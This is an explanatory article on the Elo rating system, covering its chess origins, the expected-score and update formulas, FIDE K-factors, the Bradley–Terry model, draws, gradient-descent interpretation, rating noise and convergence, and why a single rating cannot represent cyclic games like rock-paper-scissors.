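# The Elo rating system: how it updates ratings and why one number per player cannot represent intransitive games

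## What is an Elo rating, and how does a game change it?

The Elo rating system estimates players' strength from the results of their games against one another. Each player has one number, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings gives a forecast of the game between them. After the game, the rating of the player who did better than forecast goes up, and the other player's rating goes down. The system began in chess, where it is still best known, but the same arithmetic can be applied to any game that pairs two players and produces a result.

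Elo greatly simplifies a player's strength by reducing it to one number. This works well when strength runs along a single scale, but it fails for games like rock-paper-scissors, where player A can be the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A.

Arpad Elo (1903–1992) was a Hungarian-born physicist who taught at Marquette University in Milwaukee from 1926 to 1969. He was also a chess master who won or shared the Wisconsin championship nine times, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo*. According to Elo's *The Rating of Chess Players, Past and Present* (1978), the president of the United States Chess Federation (USCF) appointed a committee in 1959 to overhaul the federation's ratings, and Elo became its chairman.

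The federation was then using a system devised by Kenneth Harkness. A player's new rating after a tournament was the average rating of their opponents, plus ten points for every percentage point they had scored above 50, or minus ten for every point below. The calculation ignored the player's old rating and could go wrong when a player won or lost every game. For example, a player rated 1300 who lost every game against a field averaging 1850 received a new rating of 1850 − 500 = 1350, a gain of fifty points. ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* describes this fault and the opposite one, in which a player loses points after winning every game.

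Elo objected more generally that a formula with no derivation behind it is "likely to contain hidden assumptions which may not conform to reality". He wanted to use probability theory to convert rating differences into winning chances. At almost the same time, two Australians working for the chess association of New South Wales, György Károly and Roger Cook, arrived at a similar system on their own.

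The USCF adopted Elo's system in 1960, and FIDE, the international chess federation, followed in 1970. According to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*, Bobby Fischer led the first international list in 1971 with a rating of 2760, ahead of the reigning world champion Boris Spassky at 2690. Elo did FIDE's calculations himself until the mid-1980s.

Elo thought the method would suit any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs, and versions of it now rate teams in football, baseball and basketball. FIFA moved its official men's football ranking to a formula of this type in August 2018. Online games adopted the method early. Glickman (2000) observed in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* that most gaming sites with ratings had based them on Elo's system. Developers of game-playing AI agents use such ratings to compare successive versions of a program,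 and some public leaderboards rank language models the same way, by treating a person's preference between two models' answers as the result of a game.

### From a rating gap to an expected score

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The expected score is the result that the system predicts for a player in one game, on that same scale from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the usual modern formula for A's expected score is

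$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and B's is the same with the two ratings swapped. The two expected scores always add up to 1.

In the Elo system, the ratio of two players' expected scores, $E_A / E_B$, is $10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. At equal ratings the ratio is 1, so each player expects half a point. A lead of 400 rating points makes the ratio 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 makes it 100 to 1. The 10 and the 400 are conventions that determine how much each rating point changes the ratio. FIFA replaces the 400 with 600, so a football team needs a lead of 600 rating points for the ratio to reach 10 to 1.

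Suppose two players have ratings of 1600 and 1400. The gap is 200, so the ratio of their expected scores is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, and the favourite's expected score is 3.16/4.16 = 0.76. Where draws are possible, the expected score can be higher than the chance of winning, because it includes half a point for each draw and the formula doesn't determine how many games are drawn. A player who wins 76% of games and loses the rest averages 0.76 points per game, but so does one who wins 52% and draws the other 48%.

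The table gives expected scores for several rating gaps. The third column lists the figures FIDE officials look up, and the last two show how many points pass from one player to the other when K, the multiplier in the update, is 20.

| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score (formula) | Same, in FIDE's table | Points moved if the favourite wins | Points moved if the underdog wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
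| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 19.4 |

The table and the formula disagree slightly from 400 points on because they come from different curves. Elo computed his table from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and FIDE still uses a table of that kind. The formula with the 10 and the 400 comes from a slightly different curve that is easier to calculate with. The two agree to the second decimal over the range where most games take place.

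Only differences between ratings have meaning, because only the difference $R_B - R_A$ enters the formula. Adding 1000 points to every rating leaves every forecast the same, and the forecast for players rated 1600 and 1400 is the same as for players rated 200 and 0. Elo compared his scale to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, on which a difference of ten degrees has a definite meaning but the zero point is a matter of choice. He set the rating of a strong club player at 2000 because chess players were used to that number, and said that other numbers would have worked.

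This is also why ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared directly. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a FIDE rating of 2366 and a USCF rating of 2473, but the 107-point difference does not mean she played better in USCF games.

### The update

After the game, each player's rating changes by a multiple of the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

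The multiplier K, called the K-factor, is the step size of the update. A result and an expected score never differ by more than 1, so K is the most points a player can gain or lose in one game.

In the earlier example of players rated 1600 and 1400, suppose K = 20. If the favourite wins, they score 1 against an expected 0.76, so their rating rises by 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points to 1604.8. If they lose, their rating changes by 20 × (0 − 0.76) = −15.2 points to 1584.8. A draw lowers their rating by 5.2 points, because half a point is less than the expected 0.76.

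The underdog's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two results add up to 1, and so do the two expected scores, so one player exceeds their expected score by as much as the other falls short. If both players have the same K, the changes cancel and the total number of points in the pool stays fixed. The game works like a bet in which each player puts K times their expected score into a pot. Here the favourite puts in 15.2 points and the underdog 4.8, and the winner takes all 20. In a draw each player takes 10, so the favourite loses 5.2 points.

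If the forecast is right, the favourite's rating change averages zero. If the favourite wins 76 of a hundred games at these ratings, with the ratings held fixed, the wins add 76 × 4.8 = 364.8 points and the losses subtract 24 × 15.2 = 364.8. If the favourite is stronger than the ratings suggest and wins 85 of the hundred, the net gain is 180 points. Ratings that are too low therefore tend to rise and ratings that are too high tend to fall, at least when the forecasts are wrong in the same direction against every opponent.

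Federations seldom update ratings after each game. FIDE publishes a list on the first day of each month. For each player, it adds up the differences between result and expected score over all the games of the period, multiplies the sum by K and rounds to a whole number. The grandmaster Lajos Portisch once entered a tournament with a rating of 2635 and scored 10½ points from 16 games, when his expected total from the table was 9.66. At K = 10, the surplus of 0.84 was worth 8.4 rating points.

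### How large K should be

The larger K is, the more a rating depends on recent results rather than the longer record. Elo put the practical range at 10 to 32. According to Elo, FIDE used 10 because its events were long and its players' strength was fairly stable, while the USCF used 32 because most of its tournaments were short weekend events among players whose strength varied widely.

A larger K lets a rating catch up faster when a player improves, but it also makes the rating more sensitive to luck. If a player loses four games in a row to opponents who all have the player's own starting rating, and the rating is updated after every game, it falls by about 20 points with K = 10 and about 73 with K = 40. If the player was just unlucky, the K = 40 rating is now badly wrong. But a junior who has improved over the summer and now scores 76% against opponents of equal rating initially gains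 about 10 points per game with K = 40 and fewer than 3 with K = 10. With the smaller K, the junior's rating can stay out of date for many months.

FIDE deals with this by giving different players different values. Under the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the K-factors are:

| K | Who has it |
|---|---|
| 40 | Players new to the list, until they have completed events with at least 30 games |
| 40 | Players up to the end of the year in which they turn 18, while their rating stays under 2300 |
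| 20 | Other players, as long as their rating remains under 2400 |
| 10 | Players whose published rating has ever reached 2400, even if it later falls below |

FIDE lowers K for very active players. If K times the number of games in a rating period would exceed 700, K is reduced to the largest whole number that keeps the product within 700. For example, a junior with K = 40 who plays 25 games in a month has them rated at K = 28. FIDE (2026) lists no change to these values among the decisions of the Council and General Assembly meetings from April to September 2026, so they appear to be still in force in late 2026. FIDE (2024) applies the same values to rapid and blitz chess, which have separate rating lists.

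Unequal K-factors break the cancellation. If a newcomer with K = 40 beats an established master with K = 10 and the same rating, the newcomer gains 20 points and the master loses 5. Fifteen points have entered the pool from nowhere. When the newcomer loses, fifteen points vanish. (FIDE's arithmetic departs from the plain formula in another way too, by treating gaps above 400 points as exactly 400 for players rated below 2650.)

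In football, the size of the update depends on the match instead of the player. FIFA replaces K with a match weight, which is 25 for a World Cup qualifier and 60 for the late rounds of the World Cup. If a team with 1300 points beats a team with 1500 in a qualifier, its expected score was 0.32 on the 600-point scale, so it gains 25 × 0.68, or about 17 points. The same upset in a World Cup semi-final would earn it about 41 points.

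### Win matrices, log-odds and circles

A natural way to judge Elo ratings is to compare them with the win matrix, the table of true probabilities that each player beats each other player. For two players, the matrix contains one independent probability, because if A beats B 70% of the time, then B beats A 30% of the time, ignoring draws. For three players it contains three independent probabilities, and for ten players it contains 45. In practice nobody knows the win matrix, and people can only estimate it from games.

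These probabilities are often more convenient to write as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An even game has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A 75% favourite has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10 (using natural logarithms), and the opponent, at 25%, has −1.10. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.20, twice the value at 75%. In the Elo formula, the rating gap is proportional to the log-odds of the expected score, so 75% corresponds to a gap of 191 points and 90% to a gap of 382.

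A game is transitive if, whenever A is the favourite against B and B is the favourite against C, A is also the favourite against C. For example, three players are transitive if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. A does worse against C than against the stronger B, but the definition depends only on who the favourite is, not by how much. If A instead beats C only 45% of the time, the game is intransitive, or cyclic, because A is the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A.

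Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. In the ordinary game each move beats its victim every time, which makes for awkward arithmetic, since the log-odds of a certain win are infinite. A softened version avoids the trouble. Let three players called Rock, Paper and Scissors meet in pairs, and let each beat its usual victim only 75% of the time. The win matrix, with each row showing that player's chance of winning, is:

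| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 25% | 75% |
| Paper | 75% | – | 25% |
| Scissors | 25% | 75% | – |

Every game here has a clear favourite, equivalent to a 191-point rating gap in chess. No set of three ratings can match all these favourites, because Paper would have to be rated above Rock, Scissors above Paper, and Rock above Scissors.

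## What does Elo assume about the chance of winning?

The formula for the expected score comes from the Bradley–Terry model. In this model every player has a fixed strength, a positive number usually written π, and the chance of winning depends only on the strengths of the two players. For a game without draws,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four, as if the first player held three raffle tickets and the second held one. Strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same 75%, because only the ratio matters.

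The second form of the model uses the logarithms of the strengths. If $s = \ln \pi$, the same probability is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference $s_A - s_B$ into a probability between 0 and 1. This difference is the log-odds that A wins.

Elo ratings are these logarithms in different units: $R = 400 \log_{10} \pi$, plus any constant. A player with ten times the strength of another is rated 400 points higher. One unit of $s$ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, rating points.

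| Ratio of strengths (odds) | Difference in s (log-odds) | Rating gap | Favourite's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 120 | 67% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 | 75% |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 | 90% |
| 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 400 | 91% |
| 100 to 1 | 4.61 | 800 | 99% |

### What the model rules out

Suppose A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1. The odds in each game are the ratio of the strengths, so

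$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_C} = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} \times \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_C} = 3 \times 3 = 9$$

B's strength cancels, so A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The log-odds add up to 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20, and the rating differences add up to 191 + 191 = 382 points. A game is additive if the log-odds of A against C equal those of A against B plus those of B against C.

Additivity is much stricter than transitivity. If A beat C 80% of the time, the game would still be transitive because A would be the favourite, but no strengths could reproduce all three percentages. For ten players, all 45 win probabilities must follow from nine rating differences.

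In the softened rock-paper-scissors, Rock beats Scissors with odds of 3 to 1, and Scissors beats Paper with the same odds. The model then implies that Rock beats Paper 90% of the time, but Rock wins only 25% of the time.

The constraint follows from giving each player one strength that is the same against everybody. A's odds against C, divided by A's odds against B, equal $\pi_B / \pi_C$, which does not depend on A. So if one player's odds against C are three times their odds against B, the same must be true for every other player. Elo therefore cannot represent a player whose defensive game troubles attackers but not other defenders, because that player has, in effect, a different strength against each kind of opponent.

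The model also assumes that strengths stay constant over the games in question. If two players meet equally often in spring and autumn, and one of them scores 36% in spring and 64% in autumn, the model treats the pair as equal throughout, which is wrong for both seasons. (Elo's updating relaxes this assumption, since recent games count for more.)

Some other influences, such as playing at home or having the white pieces in chess, are easier to add and can be treated as a fixed bonus to one side's rating. The football site eloratings.net adds 100 points to the home team's rating, which gives it an expected score of 0.64 against an equally rated opponent.

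### From Zermelo to Elo

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, before Elo developed his system, in a paper translated into English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). He started from the usual chess tournament, in which all players meet each other equally often and the number of wins decides the ranking. Counting wins is less fair when some players have faced harder opponents than others, and a model of players' strengths can correct for that.

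Statisticians overlooked the paper for decades. According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, it came to their attention only in the mid-1960s, through the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser. By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had arrived at the same model independently, in a 1952 paper on experiments that compare treatments in pairs. They advised readers to compare the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale, in a passage reproduced in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*

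Elo's first version used a slightly different model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had published in 1927 for comparing pairs of things. In Elo's version, a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve centred on the player's true strength, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and the better performance wins. The difference between the two players' performances also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. The favourite's chance of winning is the share of the area under this second curve where the favourite performs better.

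Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, describe the later switch to the logistic function as purely a matter of convenience. The differences show up mainly in the underdog's chances in lopsided games:

| Rating gap | Underdog's chance, normal curve | Underdog's chance, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 400 | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| 600 | 1.7% | 3.1% |
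| 800 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

At a gap of 800 points, the underdog wins about one game in 100 under the logistic curve and about one in 430 under the normal curve. It would take a very large number of mismatched games to tell the two curves apart.

How closely the normal and logistic curves agree also depends on how they are scaled to match. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives two methods. Matching the slopes at a rating gap of zero makes the normal curve's standard deviation 1.6 times the logistic scale of 174 points, while matching the overall spread makes it 1.8 times. Elo's standard deviation of 283 points is 1.63 times the logistic scale, which is close to the first method, so the usual pair of curves agrees best for evenly matched players.

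Replacing the logistic curve with the normal curve doesn't remove the constraint on chains of players. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the normal curve implies that A beats C 91% of the time, compared with 90% under the logistic curve.

### The model and the algorithm

The Bradley–Terry model is a claim about win probabilities, and the claim may be true or false for a given group of players. Elo's update is an algorithm for estimating the players' strengths, and it produces ratings from any list of results, even one that no set of strengths could describe.

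Szczecinski points out that the rules of FIDE and FIFA use the term "expected score" without stating any probability model under which it would be an expectation. Elo derived the expected-score curve from a model, but justified the update by intuition rather than by a statistical principle. Holý and Černý stress that the link between ratings and winning chances is an assumption, which people can test against results.

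A forecast can fail because the model is wrong or because the estimated ratings are. Szczecinski shows the effect of the estimates alone by running Elo on simulated games among 30 players, whose results followed the logistic model exactly apart from a fixed home advantage. With K = 60, the forecasts fitted best when every rating gap was divided by about 1.45. After that correction, a 200-point lead gave about 69% on neutral ground, compared with 76% from the standard formula. With K averaging 20, the divisor was 1.13 and the same lead gave about 73%.

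The model was true by construction, so the shortfall came from noise in the ratings. Part of a large rating gap is usually luck, because players who have recently been lucky are rated too high and their opponents too low. If favourites in real data score slightly less than their ratings predict, that alone is weak evidence against the model.

### Estimating strengths from a full set of results

Given a complete record of games, the standard way to estimate strengths is maximum likelihood. Any proposed set of strengths gives a probability to each result. If the games are independent, multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, and the method picks the strengths that make it as large as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times player $i$ beat player $j$, the quantity to maximise is

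$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives one condition for each player, where $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ is the number of games between $i$ and $j$:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij} \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The left side is the number of games the player won, and the right side is the expected number of wins under the model. At the best-fitting strengths, the two are equal for every player. In a tournament where every pair plays the same number of games, the fitted strengths therefore rank the players in the same order as their wins.

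The conditions apply to each player's total, so the predictions for individual pairings can still be wrong. Suppose A, B and C play 20 games per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 15–5. The best-fitting strengths are about 2.13, 1 and 0.47, which puts A 131 rating points above B and B 131 above C. The model then gives A a 68% chance against B and 82% against C, for 13.6 + 16.4 = 30 expected wins. This matches A's actual total, but A won 15 games against each opponent. The model underestimates A against B and B against C, and overestimates A against C, because rating gaps add and so it can't give 75% for all three pairings.

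These equations generally have no closed-form solution, so people solve them by repetition. Zermelo's procedure starts from any positive strengths and replaces each one by

$$\pi_i' = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij} / (\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

If every player starts at 1, the first round in the example gives 30/(10 + 10) = 1.5 for A, 20/20 = 1 for B and 10/20 = 0.5 for C. With further rounds, the values converge to the ratios above.

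Zermelo's procedure can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranged the equations into a different iteration with the same solution. On simulated records of 50,000 games among 1000 players, the new iteration needed 12 rounds on average, while Zermelo's needed about 1270. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) found that this speed depends on updating players one at a time, using the latest values for each update. Updating all players simultaneously can prevent the faster version from converging.

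### When the results do not settle the strengths

Even a perfect record of results determines players' strengths only up to a common factor and their ratings only up to an added constant. Newman removes the ambiguity by setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so a player's strength is the odds of beating an average player.

A worse problem is that the best estimate of strength is infinite for a player who wins every game. Suppose A beats B in all five of their games. The probability of this record is 62% if A is 10 times as strong as B, 95% at 100 times, and 99.5% at 1000 times, and it keeps rising as the ratio grows. FIDE has the same difficulty when it calculates a performance rating, the rating that would correspond to a single event's results. By convention, it sets the performance rating for a perfect score at 800 points above the opponents' average rating.

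Results also can't determine how two groups compare if they never play each other. If two chess clubs play only internal games, the results determine the rating gaps within each club, but adding 500 points to every member of one club changes no forecast for any game they played. A single match between the clubs doesn't fix this, because the ratings of the winner's whole club can then rise without limit, as A's did after five wins.

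The exact requirement, as Han and colleagues state it, is that the graph of wins be strongly connected, meaning that however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Zermelo recognised the issue and, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (2013), devoted much of the first half of his 1929 paper to breaking tournaments into suitable groups of players. Real data often don't meet the requirement. To satisfy it, Newman dropped three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance contests and kept only the largest connected set of national teams from a year of international football.

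A common remedy is to add a little fictitious data. In one version Newman describes, each player gets two extra games against an imaginary average player, one won and one lost. After A's five straight wins over B, this gives A a strength of 3 and B a strength of ⅓. The odds are then 9 to 1 and the gap is 382 points, which is a usable forecast. This method also links the two chess clubs, since everyone has played the imaginary opponent. But the comparison between the clubs then depends entirely on the assumption that both have the same average strength.

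### Draws

The Bradley–Terry model has only wins and losses, while Elo counts a draw as half a win for each side. Maximum-likelihood fitting can treat draws the same way by adding ½ to both players' win counts. This gives usable ratings but does not predict how often the players will draw.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked backwards from the update to find a model that fits it. If $p$ is the expected score from the Elo formula, the three probabilities are

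$$P(\text{win}) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{draw}) = 2p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = (1-p)^2$$

The model treats each game as if it consisted of two independent rounds without draws. A player has probability $p$ of winning each round and must win both to win the game, while one round each is a draw. The expected score is $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, which is still the value Elo's formula gives. For a 200-point favourite, with $p$ = 0.76, the model predicts 58% wins, 36% draws and 6% losses.

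Elo implies that equal players draw exactly half their games, whatever the sport. In ten seasons of English Premier League football, about a quarter of matches were draws. Szczecinski and Djebbi found that the probabilities implied by Elo predicted the league's results poorly.

κ-Elo, a modified version of the Elo algorithm, uses a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, which has an extra parameter κ for the frequency of draws. When κ is 0, there are no draws and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When κ is 2, it becomes the model implicit in Elo, apart from a change of scale. Between equal players, the share of draws is κ/(2 + κ), so a draw rate of 25% corresponds to a κ of about 0.67. κ-Elo keeps Elo's update but takes the expected score from a curve that depends on κ.

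Elo counts a draw as half a win, and Szczecinski proved that, with three possible results, ½ is the only value for a draw that makes Elo's update correspond exactly to a probability model. The same analysis suggests that assuming the wrong draw rate makes the expected score only slightly less accurate when fewer than half of games between equal players are drawn, as in football. The wrong rate matters more in top-level chess, where draws can be more common than that.

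## Why is the update a form of gradient descent, and where do ratings settle?

Elo justified his update by intuition, but the same rule follows from gradient descent, a general method for reducing errors. Gradient descent calculates how quickly the error changes as each adjustable number changes, then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Here the adjustable numbers are the ratings, and the error measures how badly they forecast the latest game.

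### From the log loss to the update

A common measure of error for probability forecasts is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result. If $p$ is the forecast probability that A beats B, and $o$ is 1 when A wins and 0 when A loses, the loss is

$$\ell = -o \ln p - (1-o) \ln(1-p)$$

A 76% forecast has a loss of 0.27 if the favourite wins and 1.43 if the underdog wins. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 either way.

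The forecast depends on the difference between the two log-strengths, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. To find how the loss changes with A's strength, differentiate first with respect to $p$ and then with respect to $s_A$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p} = -\frac{o}{p} + \frac{1-o}{1-p} = -\frac{o-p}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial s_A} = p(1-p)$$

In the product of the two, $p(1-p)$ cancels, which leaves

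$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_A} = -(o-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_B} = o-p$$

Gradient descent subtracts a step size $\eta$ times each derivative:

$$s_A \leftarrow s_A + \eta\,(o-p), \qquad s_B \leftarrow s_B - \eta\,(o-p)$$

This is Elo's update, which changes a rating by step size × (result − expected score). No other player's strength appears in the loss, so no other rating changes. For a draw, $o = ½$ and the derivation is the same.

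One unit of $s$ is about 174 rating points, so the K-factor is $K = 174\,\eta$. Values of K from 10 to 40 correspond to step sizes from 0.06 to 0.23. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, derive the update in this way, and so do Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*

Szczecinski shows that $p(1-p)$ cancels only with the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Elo first used, the exact gradient step contains an extra factor that grows with the rating gap. At a gap of 400 points, this factor is about 27% larger than in an even game. FIDE's table-based update is therefore only approximately a gradient step. Szczecinski considers the difference unimportant in practice, because a step based on a single game is a rough approximation anyway.

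### Why convexity matters

The second derivative of the loss with respect to the difference $s_A - s_B$ is $p(1-p)$, which equals 0.25 for an even game and 0.09 for a 90% forecast. It is never negative, so the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards.

A sum of convex functions is convex, so the total loss over any record of games is convex. It therefore has no valley above its lowest point where small downhill steps could get stuck. Gradient descent on the whole record heads towards the same best fit from any starting ratings, provided the results determine the players' strengths.

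None of this depends on how the results came about. The loss is convex in the ratings whether the results fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly or contain many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Where the average change is zero

Suppose that every pair of players meets equally often and that the win probabilities stay constant. Let $P_{ij}$ be the true probability that player $i$ beats player $j$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ the probability that the ratings predict. In a game against $j$, player $i$'s rating changes on average by $K(P_{ij} - \hat p_{ij})$. The resting point is the set of ratings at which the expected change from the next game is zero for every player, which requires

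$$\sum_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \hat p_{ij} \quad \text{for every player } i$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, for updates that use many games at once, ratings settle when each player's predicted total score against the field equals the actual one. These are the maximum-likelihood equations for a batch fit, with true probabilities in place of counted wins. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that exactly one resting point exists even when the game doesn't fit the model.

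Predictions for individual pairings can still be wrong after the ratings settle. In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, the predicted score for A is too low against B and too high against C. With K = 20, A gains about 1.4 points in an average game against B and loses about 1.4 in an average game against C, so the changes cancel.

Many different win matrices lead to the same ratings, because the ratings depend only on each player's total score. If A beat B 85% of the time, B beat C 85% and A beat C 65%, the totals would still be 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, and Elo would settle at the same 131-point gaps.

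### Elo orders players by average win rate

With equal pairings, the resting point ranks players by their average win rates, just as maximum likelihood does for a finished tournament. Tang and colleagues prove this with a short argument. Imagine that each player also plays against a copy of themselves and scores half a point on average. The extra game adds ½ to both sides of the condition above, so it changes nothing, but now every player faces exactly the same set of opponents. The predicted score of a player with log-strength $x$ against that set is

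$$f(x) = \sum_j \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-s_j)}}$$

This function is the same for every player and rises with $x$. At the resting point, $f$ of each player's strength equals that player's actual total, so a player with a higher total has a higher rating. The argument also works if some players play more often than others, as long as everyone draws opponents from the same field in the same proportions.

Ranking players by Elo therefore adds no information beyond their win percentages, but the ratings also measure how far apart players are and so can be used to forecast individual games.

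The average win rate gives the right order if the stronger of any two players does at least as well as the weaker against every opponent. Otherwise it may not, even without any circles. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the favourite against both, but A's win rates add up to 1.10 and B's add up to 1.40, because B beats C so often. Elo settles with B about 77 points above A and predicts that B will win 61% of their games, when B actually wins 45%.

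### Noise and lag

At the resting point the average change is zero, but individual games still move the ratings. With K = 20, a game between equally rated players moves each rating by 10 points, whoever wins. Ratings with a constant K therefore keep fluctuating around the resting point as long as people play.

Suppose a player faces equally strong opponents whose ratings are accurate. Near an even game, one rating point changes the expected score by 1/(4 × 174), or about 1/700. If the player's rating is too high, it therefore falls by an average of K/700 of the excess per game. For K = 20, the error shrinks by 2.9% per game and falls to 37% of its original size after about 35 games.

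Luck in each game keeps adding error to a player's rating. An even game without draws moves the rating up or down by K/2, which adds K²/4 to the variance of the error, while the average movement towards the correct rating removes a fraction K/(2 × 174) of the variance. The two effects balance when the variance is 174 × K/2. For K = 20, the variance is 1740, which is a standard deviation of about 42 points.

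Szczecinski gives the same formulas for the variance and the speed, and checks them on the simulated games described earlier. When K averaged 20, the variance was 1762, close to the predicted 1740. At K = 60 it was 5807 against a predicted 5220, so the formula somewhat underestimates the variance for large steps.

| K | Standard deviation of the noise (points) | Games until an old error falls to 37% | Games until it falls to 10% |
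|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 70 | 160 |
| 20 | 42 | 35 | 80 |
| 40 | 59 | 17 | 40 |

Quadrupling K doubles the noise in a rating and cuts its lag to a quarter. The best K depends on how fast the player's strength changes. If a junior improves by one point per game, the rating trails the junior's true strength by about 70 points with K = 10, 35 with K = 20 and 17 with K = 40. Combining this lag with the noise gives typical errors of roughly 75, 55 and 60 points, so K = 20 is the best of the three. For a player whose strength is constant, K = 10 is the best.

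The noise also makes a small rating difference weak evidence that one player is better. Szczecinski suggests requiring a gap of at least $\sqrt{174K}$ points, the standard deviation of the error in a difference between two ratings, to call one player better with about 84% confidence. That is 42 points for K = 10. On FIDE's list of March 2026, neighbours among the top 20 players were less than 20 points apart. Draws reduce the luck in each game, so if half of all games were drawn, the threshold would drop to about 30 points, still more than those gaps.

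An old rule of thumb says that 30 games are enough for a reliable rating. Aldous (2017), in *Elo Ratings and the Sports Model*, describes this claim as much copied but little studied, and his simulations cast doubt on it. By the calculation above, 65% of an initial error remains after 30 games with K = 10, 42% with K = 20 and 18% with K = 40. Ignoring noise, a player who starts 200 points too low is still about 84 points too low after 30 games at K = 20. FIDE uses K = 40 for a newcomer's first 30 games, which removes most of the initial error but leaves the rating noisy.

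### Do the ratings converge?

With a constant K, ratings never stop moving, so they can't converge to fixed values. But the probability of finding a rating in a given range, say between 1500 and 1510, may still approach a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting ratings. These limiting probabilities form a stationary distribution.

The literature disagrees about whether anyone has proved that Elo has a stationary distribution. Hamilton and colleagues call the question open, even for games that fit the model. Tang and colleagues credit Aldous with a proof that doesn't assume the model. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, also credit him and give a complete proof of their own for games that fit the model, so the question is settled for at least those games.

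The doubt in Hamilton and colleagues comes from looking at exact sets of ratings. After any given number of games, only finitely many sets are possible, and nobody knows whether the process ever returns to a set it has left. A stationary distribution doesn't require such returns, because the ratings can be in each range for a stable share of the time without ever repeating exactly.

In their proof, Cortez and Tossounian compare two copies of the rating list that start from different numbers but are updated with the same game results. Suppose A and B have equal ratings in one copy, while A leads by 200 points in the other. If A wins and K = 20, the gap grows from 0 to 20 in the first copy and from 200 to 209.6 in the second. If A loses, the gaps become −20 and 169.6. Either way, the difference between the copies shrinks from 200 to 189.6. The two lists never move further apart, as long as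 K is below about 700, and in the long run they become identical, so the starting ratings stop mattering.

Cortez and Tossounian also show that this convergence is exponentially fast, although a very inaccurate starting rating takes longer to correct because one game can move it by at most $K$ points. The typical distance between the ratings and the true strengths is at most of order $\sqrt K$, which agrees with the variance formula above.

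The proof of convergence assumes that all pairs meet equally often and that the players have true strengths, but it uses the true strengths only to show that ratings far from them drift back on average. When all pairs meet equally often, the size of this drift depends only on each player's total expected score, so the argument also works for a cyclic game if the ratings' resting point replaces the true strengths.

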